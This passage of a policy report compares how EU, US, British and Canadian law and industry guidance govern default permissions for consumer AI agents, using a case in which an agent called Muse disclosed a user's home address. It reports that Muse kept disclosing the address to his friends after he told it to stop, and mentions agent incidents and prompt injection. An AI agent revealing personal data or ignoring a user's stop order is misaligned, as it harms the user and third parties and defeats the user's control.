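State rules written for technology are narrower. California's SB 327 covers physical devices, not software sold alone. From January 2027, California will also enforce rules on automated decision-making that require notice, an explanation and either an opt-out or a human appeal. In *The ADM moment*, Min takes such rules as a sign that privacy law will govern agents more than AI law will. But the rules apply to businesses making significant decisions about people, which doesn't include sorting someone's newsletters.

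### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability law doesn't require protective defaults, but it can make companies pay for harm caused by careless ones. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even when people use it through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Consumers can claim for injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. For example, someone might have a claim if an agent permanently deleted their family photos. An unwanted purchase probably wouldn't be covered because the loss is purely financial.

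US product liability is mostly state law, and courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. In many states a person can argue that a design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A block on permanent deletion seems like a fairly good example of such an alternative. But these claims often fail when the only loss is money, and a company's terms of service may limit other claims.

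In California, companies can no longer escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*). The person suing still has to show that the company did something wrong, and a permissive default setting could be part of that case.

The main 2026 proposals in Congress on frontier AI focus on testing dangerous models and letting the government block them. None appears to set default permissions for consumer agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A separate proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy would extend the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage, Vogel writes.

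The closest proposal on default settings is probably the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2025. It would require platforms to give minors the most protective settings available by default. It was written mainly for social media, and it would not protect an adult who connects her mailbox to an agent.

### Official guidance and the industry's position

Government agencies have so far issued more advice and consultations on agents in 2026 than rules. NIST, the US standards agency, asked companies and researchers for information about agent security, with answers due in March. The request creates no duties, and NIST's security guidance is generally voluntary for private companies.

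The Global Privacy Assembly, a group of data protection authorities from many countries, adopted a resolution on agentic AI in November 2026, according to the French regulator CNIL's page *AI and Education*. Its resolutions don't bind companies, though they can show where regulators agree. A separate resolution on AI in schools, from the same meeting, includes "privacy by design and default" among its eleven principles.

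The leading AI companies have set out their own view through an industry group. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security "a shared responsibility" and divides it roughly as follows:

- Developers of the underlying models assess risks and defend against prompt injection.
- Deployers, who offer the agent to users, isolate it, limit its access to what it needs, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate.
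- Makers of tools and outside services, such as shops, affect what an agent can reach and may be able to detect the limits of its authority.
- Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant.

The Forum recommends fixed limits outside the model and confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that users may click through prompts, which could create an "illusion of oversight". Much of this agrees with the evidence from consumer agents.

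The division works less well for a consumer product. A company such as Meta both develops the model and deploys the agent, and the user may never have heard of prompt injection. The Forum wants users to know how to manage agents safely, but it doesn't recommend particular starting permissions for those who never learn. A user who skips every setup screen gets the settings the company chose.

### The Muse address under each law

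Muse gave a buyer the home address of Matt Robb, who lives in Toronto, so Canadian law would normally govern his case. Canada's federal privacy law treats consent as valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand its consequences. Robb misunderstood "Allow Always", which suggests that his consent was weak, but the remedy might be a better explanation instead of a different default.

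The table imagines the same sale taking place where each of the other laws applies.

| Law | Would it cover Muse? | Would it have required a different default? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 25 | Yes | Probably, by keeping the address private until Robb agreed to give it to a buyer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably, for the downloaded app, from December 2027 | Possibly, if a regulator treated the disclosure as a security failure |
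| AI Act Article 14 | No, because Muse isn't high-risk | No |
| British product security law and SB 327 | Not as software alone | No |
| FTC's unfairness and deception rules | Yes | Not in advance, though the FTC could demand a change afterwards |
| Product liability | Yes in the EU; uncertain in the United States | No, and Robb doesn't seem to have suffered a loss that it covers |

One argument under the GDPR is that Muse didn't need Robb's address to answer whether a keyboard was available, and Robb had not accepted any offer when Muse shared the address. Article 25 also prohibits defaults that make personal data accessible to "an indefinite number" of people without the individual's intervention. That could include any stranger who might message Robb about a listing.

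Meta could reasonably argue that Robb intervened by entering the address as a pickup location and clicking "Allow Always", and that a buyer needs an address to collect something. A regulator would have to decide whether permission to answer messages was also permission to reveal where he lived. The disclosures to five of his friends would be harder to defend, because by then he had told Muse to stop. But that failure has more to do with Muse's inability to follow a restriction than with the default.

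### The case for a legal minimum

The first argument for a legal minimum is that agents can harm people who never agreed to deal with them. Usman, who drove his family to an empty apartment, was one such person, and people who email a Muse user are in a similar position. Even well-informed customers choosing between agents have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

Developers can also loosen voluntary defaults at any time, as OpenClaw's did in the spring. A legal minimum would let a cautious company keep its protections without worrying that a competitor will win users by asking them fewer questions.

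Harm from agents can also take a long time to surface. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The record includes only disclosed incidents, so it can't show how common harm is, but it does suggest that waiting for complaints is a slow way to find bad defaults.

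### The case against fixing settings in law

AI agents change much faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, more than five years before its main duties begin. Consumer agents barely existed then and have since gained millions of users, so a list of required settings written in 2022 would not have been useful for them.

A law could also lock in the wrong protection. Lawmakers in early 2026 might have required a person to approve every risky command. Anthropic's automated reviewer later blocked dangerous commands far more often than its human testers refused them, so such a law might have forced companies to keep the weaker control, at least for coding. The backlash against the seat-belt interlock also suggests that unpopular rules may not last.

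Strict defaults also have drawbacks for users. The Forum points out that permissions that expire after every task would interfere with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox each day. Someone with a disability may depend on an agent that finishes an errand without repeated prompts.

These objections are stronger against rules that prescribe a particular screen or prompt than against rules that require a short list of results. A law could require that a new agent can't permanently delete files, spend money or disclose a home address until the user has specifically allowed it, and that its stop control works before its first action. Companies could meet those requirements with prompts, fixed limits or something better, and an inspector could test them with a new account. The hard part would be defining "specifically" so that an "Allow everything" button doesn't satisfy the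 law.

The EU may be able to require secure defaults in downloaded agents without a new law. Technical standards under the Cyber Resilience Act could define a secure default for them, and the Commission can write specifications itself in some circumstances. It has already objected to the radio equipment standard letting users skip setting a password. National governments couldn't simply add stricter cybersecurity requirements for products the Act covers. An agent that people use only through a website would still need a different rule.
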